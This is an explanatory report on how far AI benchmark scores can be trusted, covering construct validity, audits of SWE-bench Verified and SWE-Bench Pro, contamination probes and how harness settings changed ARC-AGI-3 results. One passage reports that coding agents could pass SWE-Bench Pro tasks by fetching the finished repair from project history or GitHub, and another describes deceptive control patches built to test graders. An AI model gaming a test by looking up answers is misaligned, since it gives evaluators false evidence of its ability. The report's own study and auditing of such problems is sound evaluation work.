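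Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers, which developers can also use as questions when choosing a test. Makers should define what they want to measure, measure only that, and choose representative items. They should explain the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyze the models' errors, and argue for the benchmark's validity.

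As an example, Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its makers wrote the problems from scratch, had people check the answers and reported results over several runs. But they didn't analyze errors or hold back items to detect contamination, and models did significantly worse on similar new questions written by other researchers. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics. They are less comfortable with using it as evidence of "logical reasoning", because its makers say the problems also demand reading comprehension and nobody has separated the two.

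### How to establish it

Researchers disagree about how a developer should support a claim that a model has an abstract ability such as reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl proposed a *nomological network*, a map of how an ability should relate to other abilities and to things people can observe. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks this is the best approach for language models. For example, the leading theory of human intelligence links reasoning to narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, and to other abilities, such as working memory. Freiesleben wants researchers to draw up a map like this before they build a benchmark, and then check whether the scores fit. The theory describes people, and Freiesleben accepts that the map for language models may turn out differently, but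 argues that starting from the human one keeps "reasoning" close to what readers think it means.

Desai and colleagues checked rankings in this way for 17 capability benchmarks grouped under four labels, including reasoning and knowledge. If the labels picked out separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Often they didn't, and in some cases tests with the same format agreed more than tests of the same supposed ability. A developer therefore can't assume that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark measures reasoning in particular. Reasoning and knowledge may still be separate abilities in a language model, because a model with more computing behind it may be better at both.

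Messick, and later the measurement theorist Michael Kane, treated validation as building an argument. The tester states how people will interpret and use a score, lists the assumptions behind that interpretation, and gives evidence for each. The four premises above follow this pattern, and Salaudeen and colleagues borrow from it. Freiesleben objects that the approach is so broad that it is hard to say where validity has been established, and that it offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" is. His objection seems right for claims about abstract abilities, and Kane accepted that these usually need a network as well. The objection matters much less for a claim about bug reports, because everyone already knows what counts as success.

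The psychologist Denny Borsboom set a stricter condition, that the ability must exist in whoever takes the test and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Researchers have traced some narrow behaviors of language models, such as addition, to parts inside the models, but Freiesleben thinks they are far from doing this for reasoning. A developer that accepted Borsboom's condition could make almost no claims about abstract abilities today.

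Kearns takes a statistical approach. Factor analysis, the standard method in psychology, looks for a few underlying abilities that would explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. On language models it tends to find one dominant factor that mostly reflects size. Zhu reports that in Kearns's data this factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests shared. A naive reader could mistake it for general intelligence when it mainly shows which models are bigger. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* separates the steps:

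model size → capabilities → benchmark scores, with measurement error

In one statistical model, an AI model's size affects its capabilities, its capabilities affect its benchmark scores, and each score contains some error. This statistical model fit results from a large public leaderboard of open models better than ordinary factor analysis did, by measures that penalize complexity. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than methods that use scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's size and its performance.

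Kearns hopes that combining many imperfect tests of mathematics will give a good estimate of mathematical ability, because their errors will average out. Averaging reduces errors that differ from test to test, but if all the tests have leaked into the training data, the average will be inflated too.

Zhu applied similar methods to newer models, using release dates in place of model sizes, which developers mostly don't publish. Four of the 12 benchmarks were "economic" ones, such as GDPval, which are supposed to reflect paid work. Zhu tested whether they measure anything beyond general test-taking ability. Factor analysis suggested that they don't, because the economic benchmarks didn't form a group of their own. But in a prediction test using the methods that fit best, several factors predicted scores on an economic benchmark better than one general factor did. The improvement was small,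 about 4% of the variation in scores, and it reversed with another family of methods. Several factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, so the result is weak evidence that the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. Zhu concludes that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should say which kind of test the claim rests on.

ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", starts by rating the tasks. The ADeLe Team, which published the method in *Nature* in 2026, argues that factor analysis suits people better than AI models. The analysis misses any ability that all current models have, or that none has, because such an ability can't explain differences between them. The results also change as new models arrive, and separate studies of language models have found one, two and three underlying factors. So the team fixed 18 abilities in advance, including reasoning, attention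 and knowledge of various sciences. Experts wrote a scale for each, and the team used the scales to rate how much of each ability a test item demands. Plotting a model's success rate against the demand level for an ability shows roughly where the model starts to fail. Repeating this for every ability gives a profile of 18 levels, which the team can compare with the demands of a new task to predict whether the model will succeed.

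The ratings also show which abilities a benchmark requires, which may differ from those its makers claim. The ADeLe Team compared claimed and measured abilities for 14 benchmarks. SciBench, a set of college science problems, had the closest match, with two of its five listed abilities both claimed and measured. For nine of the 14, including the reading sections of law school and college admission exams, none of the claimed abilities were among those measured. This partly reflects how ADeLe defines the abilities and its threshold for counting one as measured, so a benchmark's makers could reasonably dispute the results.

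The predictions are more convincing because they can turn out wrong. The team predicted the success of 15 models on items from tasks that the predictor had not been trained on. When one item that a model passed was compared with one that it failed, the predictor gave the passed item the higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The predictions are useful but far from certain for any single item. The models are now old, with OpenAI's o1 among the newest, and the ADeLe Team calls for new versions to keep up with stronger models and agents. A profile like this would be more informative to a buyer than a single score if it still predicts well for current models.

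### Whether to keep scores at all

Some critics would prefer that developers stop using most benchmark scores as evidence, partly because the scores lack meaningful units. Five more points on SWE-bench Verified means 25 more items solved, but nobody can say how much more ability that is, or whether it equals five points on GPQA. Averages also hide what changed. If a new model fixes 20 bugs that its predecessor couldn't but fails on 20 that its predecessor could fix, the score stays the same, even though the new model may fail at tasks for which users relied on the old one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims" because they lack evidence for construct validity.

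These complaints are fair, but most of them also apply to the alternatives. Expert grades on real jobs are also averages over a limited set of tasks, and a reader has to accept the same four premises to generalize from them. A developer can show what changed by publishing results item by item. Finding a meaningful unit is harder. The research group METR rates tasks by how long they take people, which at least gives a result in minutes or hours, though the ADeLe Team finds that one dimension predicts less well than many. *The Benchmark Trap* also concludes too quickly that a benchmark is useless if evidence of its validity is missing. If a benchmark's makers never checked its validity, we don't know how good it is, and it may be good enough to support a modest claim.

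Defenders of benchmark scores point out that benchmarks are inexpensive to run and that their items are fixed before testing. A developer can show only the best of 50 demonstrations, but once it has chosen a benchmark and a model, it has to report failures along with successes. This protection is partial because the developer can still choose among benchmarks and variants, as the launches of 2025 and 2026 showed.

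In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He agrees with all the standard criticisms he lists, including gaming and poor transfer to the real world. But he thinks anyone who accepts that AI has made real progress must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked, because competition on them was the main way the field advanced.

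His explanation is that rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. Models that did well on ImageNet, the picture classification benchmark, also did well on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web data that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a similar result from 2019, when researchers made a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed. The old benchmark was still a good guide to which model was better, even though it overstated how accurate the models would be on the new test set.

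Hardt doesn't think this stability automatically extends to language models. They train on huge amounts of web text, and one model may have trained on far more material resembling the test than another. He compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. Developers also combine many tests into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

Letting every model practice on the task before the test may remedy the cramming problem. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, disagreed when models were tested without practice, but became much more consistent after each model had practiced. This suits researchers who want to know which model has more potential. It is less useful to buyers, who get the model without the practice.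 The method also requires permission to train the model, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

The best reply to the defenders is that some questions need more than a ranking. Koyejo, who also worked on *Measurement to Meaning*, compares a benchmark to a compass, useful for finding a direction, and says critics are attacking its use as a certificate that a system is ready. A research team that misreads a score usually loses some training time, but when a developer releases a model that isn't ready, the users bear the consequences. A company can try a model on a small scale before relying on it. A regulator often has to decide on the evidence available beforehand, while developers work to pass whatever test it sets.

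Benchmarks may also have slowed some of the progress that Hardt credits them with. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, agree that shared tests made results comparable. But they note that around 2000, support vector machines looked stronger than neural networks on benchmarks, and researchers shifted their attention to them. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. We can't know how much sooner that would have happened without the benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks and add other kinds of evaluation.

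Reformers, including Salaudeen and colleagues, would keep the score but treat it as one premise in an argument. The developer would state its claim, report the score, and explain why the other premises hold. This answers the complaint that scores mean little alone, and it keeps the easy comparisons that researchers rely on. It also lets readers see the weak step in the argument and challenge it.

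The obvious worry is that developers release models days apart, while a proper case for an ability like reasoning could take months. Salaudeen and colleagues admit that nobody has yet built the network of related abilities that such a case would often need. A developer could also write a long, impressive argument that hides a bad premise, and most readers would still skip to the ranking. The reform would not achieve much unless outsiders checked the arguments.

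But the amount of work depends on what the developer wants to claim. A developer with only a SWE-bench score can still report that score on launch day. It needs the longer argument only if it wants readers to conclude more than that.

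## Checking that the test is sound

Even the modest claim that a model "solves 80% of SWE-bench Verified" depends on the benchmark's own tests. If they reject correct patches or accept incomplete ones, the percentage will be wrong however carefully the developer runs them. To find out, somebody has to audit the benchmark, in roughly this order:

1. Sample items that models fail and items that they pass.
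2. Have experts review them.
3. Classify the faults.
4. Probe models for memorized answers.
5. Recalculate the scores without the bad items.
6. Publish the verdict on every item.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and the replacement it had recommended, SWE-Bench Pro, in July. Both audits found serious faults in the tests, and neither covered all six steps.

### Which items to review

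In the six months before the February audit, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It picked 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%).

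OpenAI's audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 items it reviewed, or 59.4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of all the benchmark's tasks were flawed, which the audit doesn't show. OpenAI reviewed only items that o3 had trouble with, where faults are most likely, so we can't apply the same rate to the other 362. The 82 flawed items are 16.4% of the full 500, and the real share may well be higher because the engineers did not review the rest.

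Reviewing only failures also limits which faults can be found. The engineers had a good chance of finding tests that reject correct patches, because those tests cause failures, but they mostly didn't see the passes caused by tests that accept incomplete patches. Reviewing a small random sample of passes would help a lot. If reviewers checked 60 and found nothing wrong, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all passes were undeserved.

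It also matters whose failures the developer samples. If OpenAI dropped only the faulty items that o3 failed, its own models would probably gain more than Anthropic's, which may have failed different faulty items. A fairer sample would include failures by several developers' models.

The July audit, which OpenAI describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, was broader. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one, AI agents with access to each task's code investigated it several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public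 tasks), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither count includes any broken tasks that the filter missed among the other 445.

### Faults that lower scores and faults that raise them

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of how code is organized. In one SWE-bench Verified item, pylint-4551, the task is to make these diagrams show "type hints", the notes programmers add about what kind of data a function expects. The original fix added a function named `get_annotation`. The tests import this function by name, but the bug report never mentions the name. If a model fixes the diagrams with a function called anything else, the tests crash before they check any diagrams.

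In the February audit, 35.5% of the 138 items had tests that were too strict in this way. Another 18.8% had tests for things the description left out. For example, a change to SymPy, a mathematics package, had fixed three separate problems with one function. The benchmark item describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three, so models often fixed the problem it describes and still failed.

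The July audit sorted faults into four types. Overly strict tests, underspecified instructions and misleading instructions usually make a model look worse than it is. Low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature, make it look better, because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the automated review chose it in 4.1%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews, and it suggests that a developer relying on agents alone could miss many of the faults that make its model look better than it is.

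Scores also rise when the model can look up the answer. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that tracks models' scores on a public dashboard, found this on SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that agents could find the finished repair in the project's saved history or download it from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, but warned that the official copies of the test might still have the problem and that stronger models might find other ways to get the answer.

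Test faults that raise scores don't reliably cancel out those that lower them. An overly strict test can do both, failing a model that solves the problem independently while passing one that has memorized the original names.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, used a program to search tests for names, file paths and exact messages that the task never states. On SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark, 25 of the 98 tasks had a test that depended on a name or path the agent could not have inferred. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. Removing the affected tests barely changed the agents' ranking, but it did change their scores on individual projects. ImageNet's rankings were similarly more stable than its scores.

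### Counting the passes on broken tasks

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. We can work out how much of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks:

0.803 × 731 ≈ 587 passes, which leaves 144 failures

249 broken tasks − 144 failures = 105

200 broken tasks − 144 failures = 56

Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model still passed at least 105 broken tasks by the engineers' count, or 56 by the automated review's. The true numbers are probably higher, because some failures must have been on sound but hard tasks.

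The model could have passed some of these tasks without having memorized the answers, because their tests had low coverage and an incomplete fix can pass such tests. The 9.4% comes to about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of them, at least 36 of its passes came from tasks whose main fault should have made them harder. It may have memorized those answers, but it may also have guessed well, since a model can often predict from a project's code what its programmers would name a new function. OpenAI says that strict tests reject "many" correct patches, so presumably some correct patches get through.

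The same calculation is harder to reconcile with the February audit. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, which leaves about 22 failures. Mythos 5 must therefore have passed about 60 or more of the 82 items that OpenAI had called "extremely difficult or impossible" for any model or person. It may have remembered the answers, or the engineers may have been too quick to call items impossible. Either way, the slowdown near 80% did not mark the highest score possible. SWE-bench Verified is now close to saturation, so a small lead among the top models could easily depend on which of them happen to pass the faulty items.

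### Probing for memorized answers

OpenAI first suspected its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, Django's tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the description never clearly asks for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added the setting "around 4.1 or 4.2".

To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For every item, GPT-5 received the label, the description, the original fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to show what it remembered, and could change tactics along the way. A separate model graded each answer from "none" to "strong" for signs of contamination. When the signs were strong, another check confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI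 staff reviewed the examples by hand before publishing them.

In these probes, all three models reproduced details of at least some items. Given a fragment of a Django bug report about missing usernames, GPT-5.2 produced the repair, including a check for missing passwords that the fragment did not mention. Gemini 3 Flash also recalled the username repair. A good programmer might have guessed the password check, but Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from an item about the astronomy package Astropy, which is much harder to explain as a guess.

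These probes show that the repairs were in the training data, but not how many points each model gained from them, because OpenAI published examples, not a count of the items each model remembered. A model can also have seen a repair without being able to use it. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* makes this argument about a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program they can run but not read, saying that even if the original code was in the training data, a model can't necessarily get from the program's behavior back to the code. On the other hand, a model that fails every probe may still have learned something useful from the answers.

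Another method is to compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar items. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), the software researcher Jatin Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two older programming benchmarks. Models did better on the items most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may not be due to memory, since common problems also tend to be easier.

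Testers can avoid this difficulty by rewriting the items. *Benchmark Contamination* summarizes the contamination analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the items in CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, were in Anthropic's training data, so the company made new versions of 100 of them. Models scored slightly higher on the new versions, which suggests that memorization hadn't raised the original scores much, provided the new versions weren't easier. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, because many of the images were in the training data and equivalent questions were hard to write.

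### Rescoring, and the footnotes

Two launches in April 2026 mentioned memorization in footnotes. In the GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI put an asterisk beside SWE-Bench Pro, one of the tests on which Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5. Ganhotra quotes the note as saying that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". The asterisk is on the name of the test, so the note applies to both models' scores, though the newsletter Natural 20, in *I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow*, took it as a warning about Anthropic's result.

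A week earlier, Anthropic had written in a footnote to its Opus 4.7 results that its checks flagged some of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench, including Verified and Pro, and that Opus 4.7 still led Opus 4.6 without them. This is better than a warning alone because Anthropic rescored the models. But the footnote doesn't include the number of problems removed or the resulting scores. It also compares two models from the same company, which may well have trained on much of the same material, and it doesn't help a buyer choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

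Anthropic recalculated Mythos Preview's SWE-bench results using many different cutoffs for excluding patches that looked memorized. The model kept a substantial lead at every cutoff, so readers don't have to trust Anthropic's choice of cutoff, though they still have to trust its method of spotting memorized patches.

Outsiders can't rescore models on the sound items unless the auditor says which items are bad. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published the results of its SWE-Bench Pro audit but not its verdicts on individual tasks. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks were not broken. Mythos 5, which R&D World lists at 80.3%, could have passed from 70% to 100% of those. GPT-5.5, whose 58.6% comes to about 428 passes, could have passed from 37% to 89%. Because these ranges overlap, we can't be sure from the totals which model did better on the sound tasks.

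Ganhotra wants a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, any steps taken to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer would report both scores. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to developers' internal tests, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE.

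Auditing a test is expensive. OpenAI needed at least 828 reviews in February, with at least six engineers on each of 138 items, and 1,430 in July, with five engineers on each of 286 tasks. Few organizations could afford that for every test in a launch table. That expense is the best argument for publishing the labels, because once one organization has paid for an audit, everyone else can rescore their models for almost nothing. Ding has released corrected lists of tests, so this is clearly practical. Until it becomes normal, a buyer or journalist can at least ask how many items the auditors reviewed, whether those included items the model had passed, and how the score changed when the auditors removed the faulty items.

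### Retiring a test on which rivals do well

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, when its models were far behind on that test. R&D World's June table lists Claude Fable 5 at 80.0% and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. Sina's *双标?!* ("Double standard?!", 2026), a repost on a Chinese news site, relays complaints that OpenAI rejected the test right after xAI's Grok 4.5 also overtook GPT-5.5. The Decoder had raised a similar suspicion in February, noting that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open-source ones.

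Independent evidence supports the findings, although the timing does look convenient. In May the company Datacurve had compared SWE-Bench Pro with its own new test, DeepSWE. According to Noqta, Datacurve had a language model judge 789 attempts at 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and concluded that the benchmark had graded about a third of the attempts incorrectly. Datacurve had a product to promote, and its sample of tasks was small. Still, it had no obvious reason to help OpenAI, and it got a similar answer by a different method. OpenAI had also published evidence against its own GPT-5.2 in February.

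Retiring the test also doesn't make the rival's lead disappear. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (Mercor, 2026) reports scores of 65.5% for Fable 5 and 40.8% for GPT-5.5 on APEX-SWE, a separate coding benchmark. Results on Senior SWE-Bench are more mixed. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved more tasks when only basic correctness counted (56.8% to 46.5%), but Fable 5 led when the code also had to meet quality standards (29.1% to 15.9%). A developer that can choose which tests to drop can therefore still influence which model appears to be ahead.

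Even if the audit is entirely accurate, it is a problem if developers look for faults only in tests they are losing, because the tests they do well on will go unexamined. A developer could prevent this by committing, before it knows the scores, to audit every benchmark in its launch table. If it also published the audit's labels, a rival could check whether the "broken" tasks were really broken, so nobody would need to guess at the developer's motives.

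### What to use instead

An audit may find that a benchmark can't be fixed. OpenAI concluded in July that experienced developers should write new tests specifically for models, because bug reports and the tests that accompany them were written for people who could discuss them with one another. OpenAI's expert-written test, GDPval, takes this approach for other kinds of work. Most other remedies deal with leaks better than with bad tests.

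| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Keeps items and answers out of training data | Outsiders can't look for faults |
| Newly written items | No earlier answers exist, and the tests can match the instructions | Expert time, and a break in the record of scores |
| Dated items | Testers can use only items newer than a model's training data | Constant collection, and different items for different models |
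| Canary strings | Developers can filter the benchmark's files out of training data | Very cheap, but depends on developers' cooperation |

A canary string is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that developers can recognize them and exclude them from training data. It would have done little for SWE-bench, because the repairs are also in the public code of projects like Django, which doesn't contain the string. Dated items work better. LiveCodeBench, for example, sorts its programming problems by date, so testers can pick ones that appeared after a model's training ended. But there may be few recent problems, and two models with different training dates may not be tested on the same ones.

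Private tests give stronger protection, but their tasks are expensive to obtain. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from real companies that isn't on the public internet, but it has only ten tasks. The company ran them 640 times across eight combinations of model and harness. This reduces the effect of luck on each task, but ten tasks still can't represent a whole profession. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench because its items were public, whereas a private benchmark with overly strict tests like pylint's could mislead people for much longer.

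New items make it harder to follow progress. The software company Cognition replaced its coding test in October 2026, complaining that most such benchmarks saturate quickly. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists six models whose scores fell by 9 to 26 points from the previous version, and one of them, SWE-2, dropped from third place to last. The scores fell because the new tasks are larger and the standards are higher, not because the models had become worse, so a reader can't compare scores from the two versions.

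New items can be faulty too. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* tries to avoid overly strict tests by having an AI agent adapt the tests to each solution, following instructions from experts. This should keep a model from failing just because it picked an unexpected function name, but the agent's mistakes can now affect the score.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) checks the graders before testing any model. Practicing engineers wrote 100 new tasks, and Pigott released 24 of them and kept 76 private. For every task, the engineer's own solution must get full marks and the unmodified code must get zero. Nearly half of the tasks also come with control patches. Some are correct solutions that take a different route, which an overly strict grader would reject. Others are lazy or deliberately deceptive, and a weak grader would accept them. These checks are especially important because Pigott chose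 the final tasks for being difficult for current models, and a broken task can look difficult. A developer that lacks the resources to write 100 new tasks could still write control patches for a sample of tasks from the benchmark it already uses.

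## Reporting the test setup and the margin of error

A test score depends on how the test is run as well as on the model. The harness controls what the model sees and remembers. *Reasoning effort*, a setting on many current models, controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Testers also choose the tools, the number of attempts and the budget. Someone who knows only the model's name therefore can't repeat the test or tell whether a rival's score is comparable.

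### What ARC-AGI-3 asks

The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. At each turn, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells, written out as text, and a list of the moves it may make. It doesn't receive the rules or the goal. As the foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan a sequence of moves.

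The score depends on how many moves the model needs. About 500 members of the public played the games, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among the people who completed it. A model scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more moves than the baseline. People can solve all of the games, but a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

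Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best score ARC Prize had verified was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the lead.

### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI found the 7.8% puzzling because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

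OpenAI changed both things. With *retained reasoning*, the model keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next. With *compaction*, it summarizes a conversation that gets too long instead of losing its beginning. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text.

The 7.8% comes from a different set of games, which ARC Prize calls "semi-private" because it doesn't publish them but has to send them to developers' servers during a test. A reader who compared 38.3% with 7.8% would conclude that the settings raised the score fivefold, when on the same games they roughly tripled it.

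Zeng and colleagues got a much higher score from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using a harness called Schema. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and plan its moves inside the program. The model scored 95.35% on the public games, partly because the team used a higher reasoning effort to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The model had previously scored 13% and 38% on the same games.

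### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The *standard harness* is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The *provider adapter* uses the developer's own features for managing memory. For Astra, it kept the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize couldn't read, and compacted long conversations. ARC Prize reports the score and cost at every level of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

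| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

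With the adapter, Astra did better with reasoning effort set to none than at maximum effort with the standard harness. It also cost less at every effort level. Where Astra solved the same game at the same effort with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) and were about 3.7 times as fast, because the model remembered what it had learned and didn't have to learn it again.

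With the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Without reasoning effort, the model may have put more of its thinking into the notes that the harness keeps. The difference may also be luck, because ARC Prize's testing policy bases each score on a single run. The policy also caps a run at $10,000, but all 12 of these runs cost more, so readers can't rely on it to know the budget.

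### How 99.9% came to stand beside 7.8%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states in its second paragraph that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A table near the end lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but each score comes from a different setup. Astra used OpenAI's harness and the best of six effort levels. Sol and Opus 5 both used the standard harness, but ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort because time was short, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

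OpenAI did disclose part of this. In a footnote, it says that it ran Astra with a harness that "changes two settings to better match real-world performance" and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The footnote doesn't mention the 62.7% or the other two models' different harness. A chart may have included a further caveat. In kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra*, a commenter quoted OpenAI as estimating that Sol would score about 30% with Astra's harness.

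A fair comparison therefore uses the same harness for both scores. With the standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, a gap of about 55 points. With OpenAI's harness, they are 99.9% and roughly 30%, a gap of perhaps 70 points. Both are large improvements, but comparing 99.9% with 7.8% mixes the two harnesses and overstates the gap as 92 points.

The mixed version is the one that spread. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the site's own launch coverage had repeated it without the caveat. The claim that Astra had reached human parity also depended on the harness. Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize measured that with the adapter.

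The Next Web also reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five other figures after publication. Astra's reported rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the harness, the run and the version of the model. That is true, and it is a good reason to print a margin of error. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that a company revising a published figure should say what changed.

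According to The Next Web, a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. That matches the adapter result at maximum effort, while the 99.9% matches the result at high effort. OpenAI says it reports the highest score at any effort level, which is a mild form of testing several variants and announcing the best. The choice of effort level makes little difference when scores are this close to 100%, but with the standard harness it changed Astra's score by as much as 45 points.

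### A common harness or a tailored one

ARC Prize designed its standard harness to test the model rather than the people who build software around it. In tests with Duke University, which The Decoder reported in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. A score like 97.1% mostly reflects the work of whoever wrote the harness. A common harness also lets readers compare developers without wondering who put in more engineering effort.

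OpenAI objects that nobody uses the model this way. Its products ChatGPT and Codex, a programming tool, both retain reasoning and compact long conversations, and OpenAI trains its models to work under those conditions. Using the same minimal harness for every model can also be unfair. If the harness discards private reasoning, it penalizes a model that does most of its thinking there more than one that writes everything into visible notes.

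Both arguments are sound, because they concern different claims. Comparing how well models learn unfamiliar games requires a common harness, but a buyer who wants to know what a product will do needs results from the product's own harness and needs to know whether that harness will be available. OpenAI's two settings come with its newer programming interface, so a company that still uses the older one may get a result closer to the standard one.

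It also matters whether anyone designed the harness for the test. OpenAI's two settings are general features that would help with any long task, so the 99.9% is much better evidence of ability than the 97.1% from the handmade harness. Schema falls in between, because its creators built it for games with hidden rules but not for any particular game. A developer can settle most doubts by running its harness on tasks its engineers never saw while building it.

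ARC Prize now reports both results, and the most recent ones show why a single column isn't enough. Most of the figures below come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), but the adapter score for Astra's September version comes from ARC Prize itself.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not labeled) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
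| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

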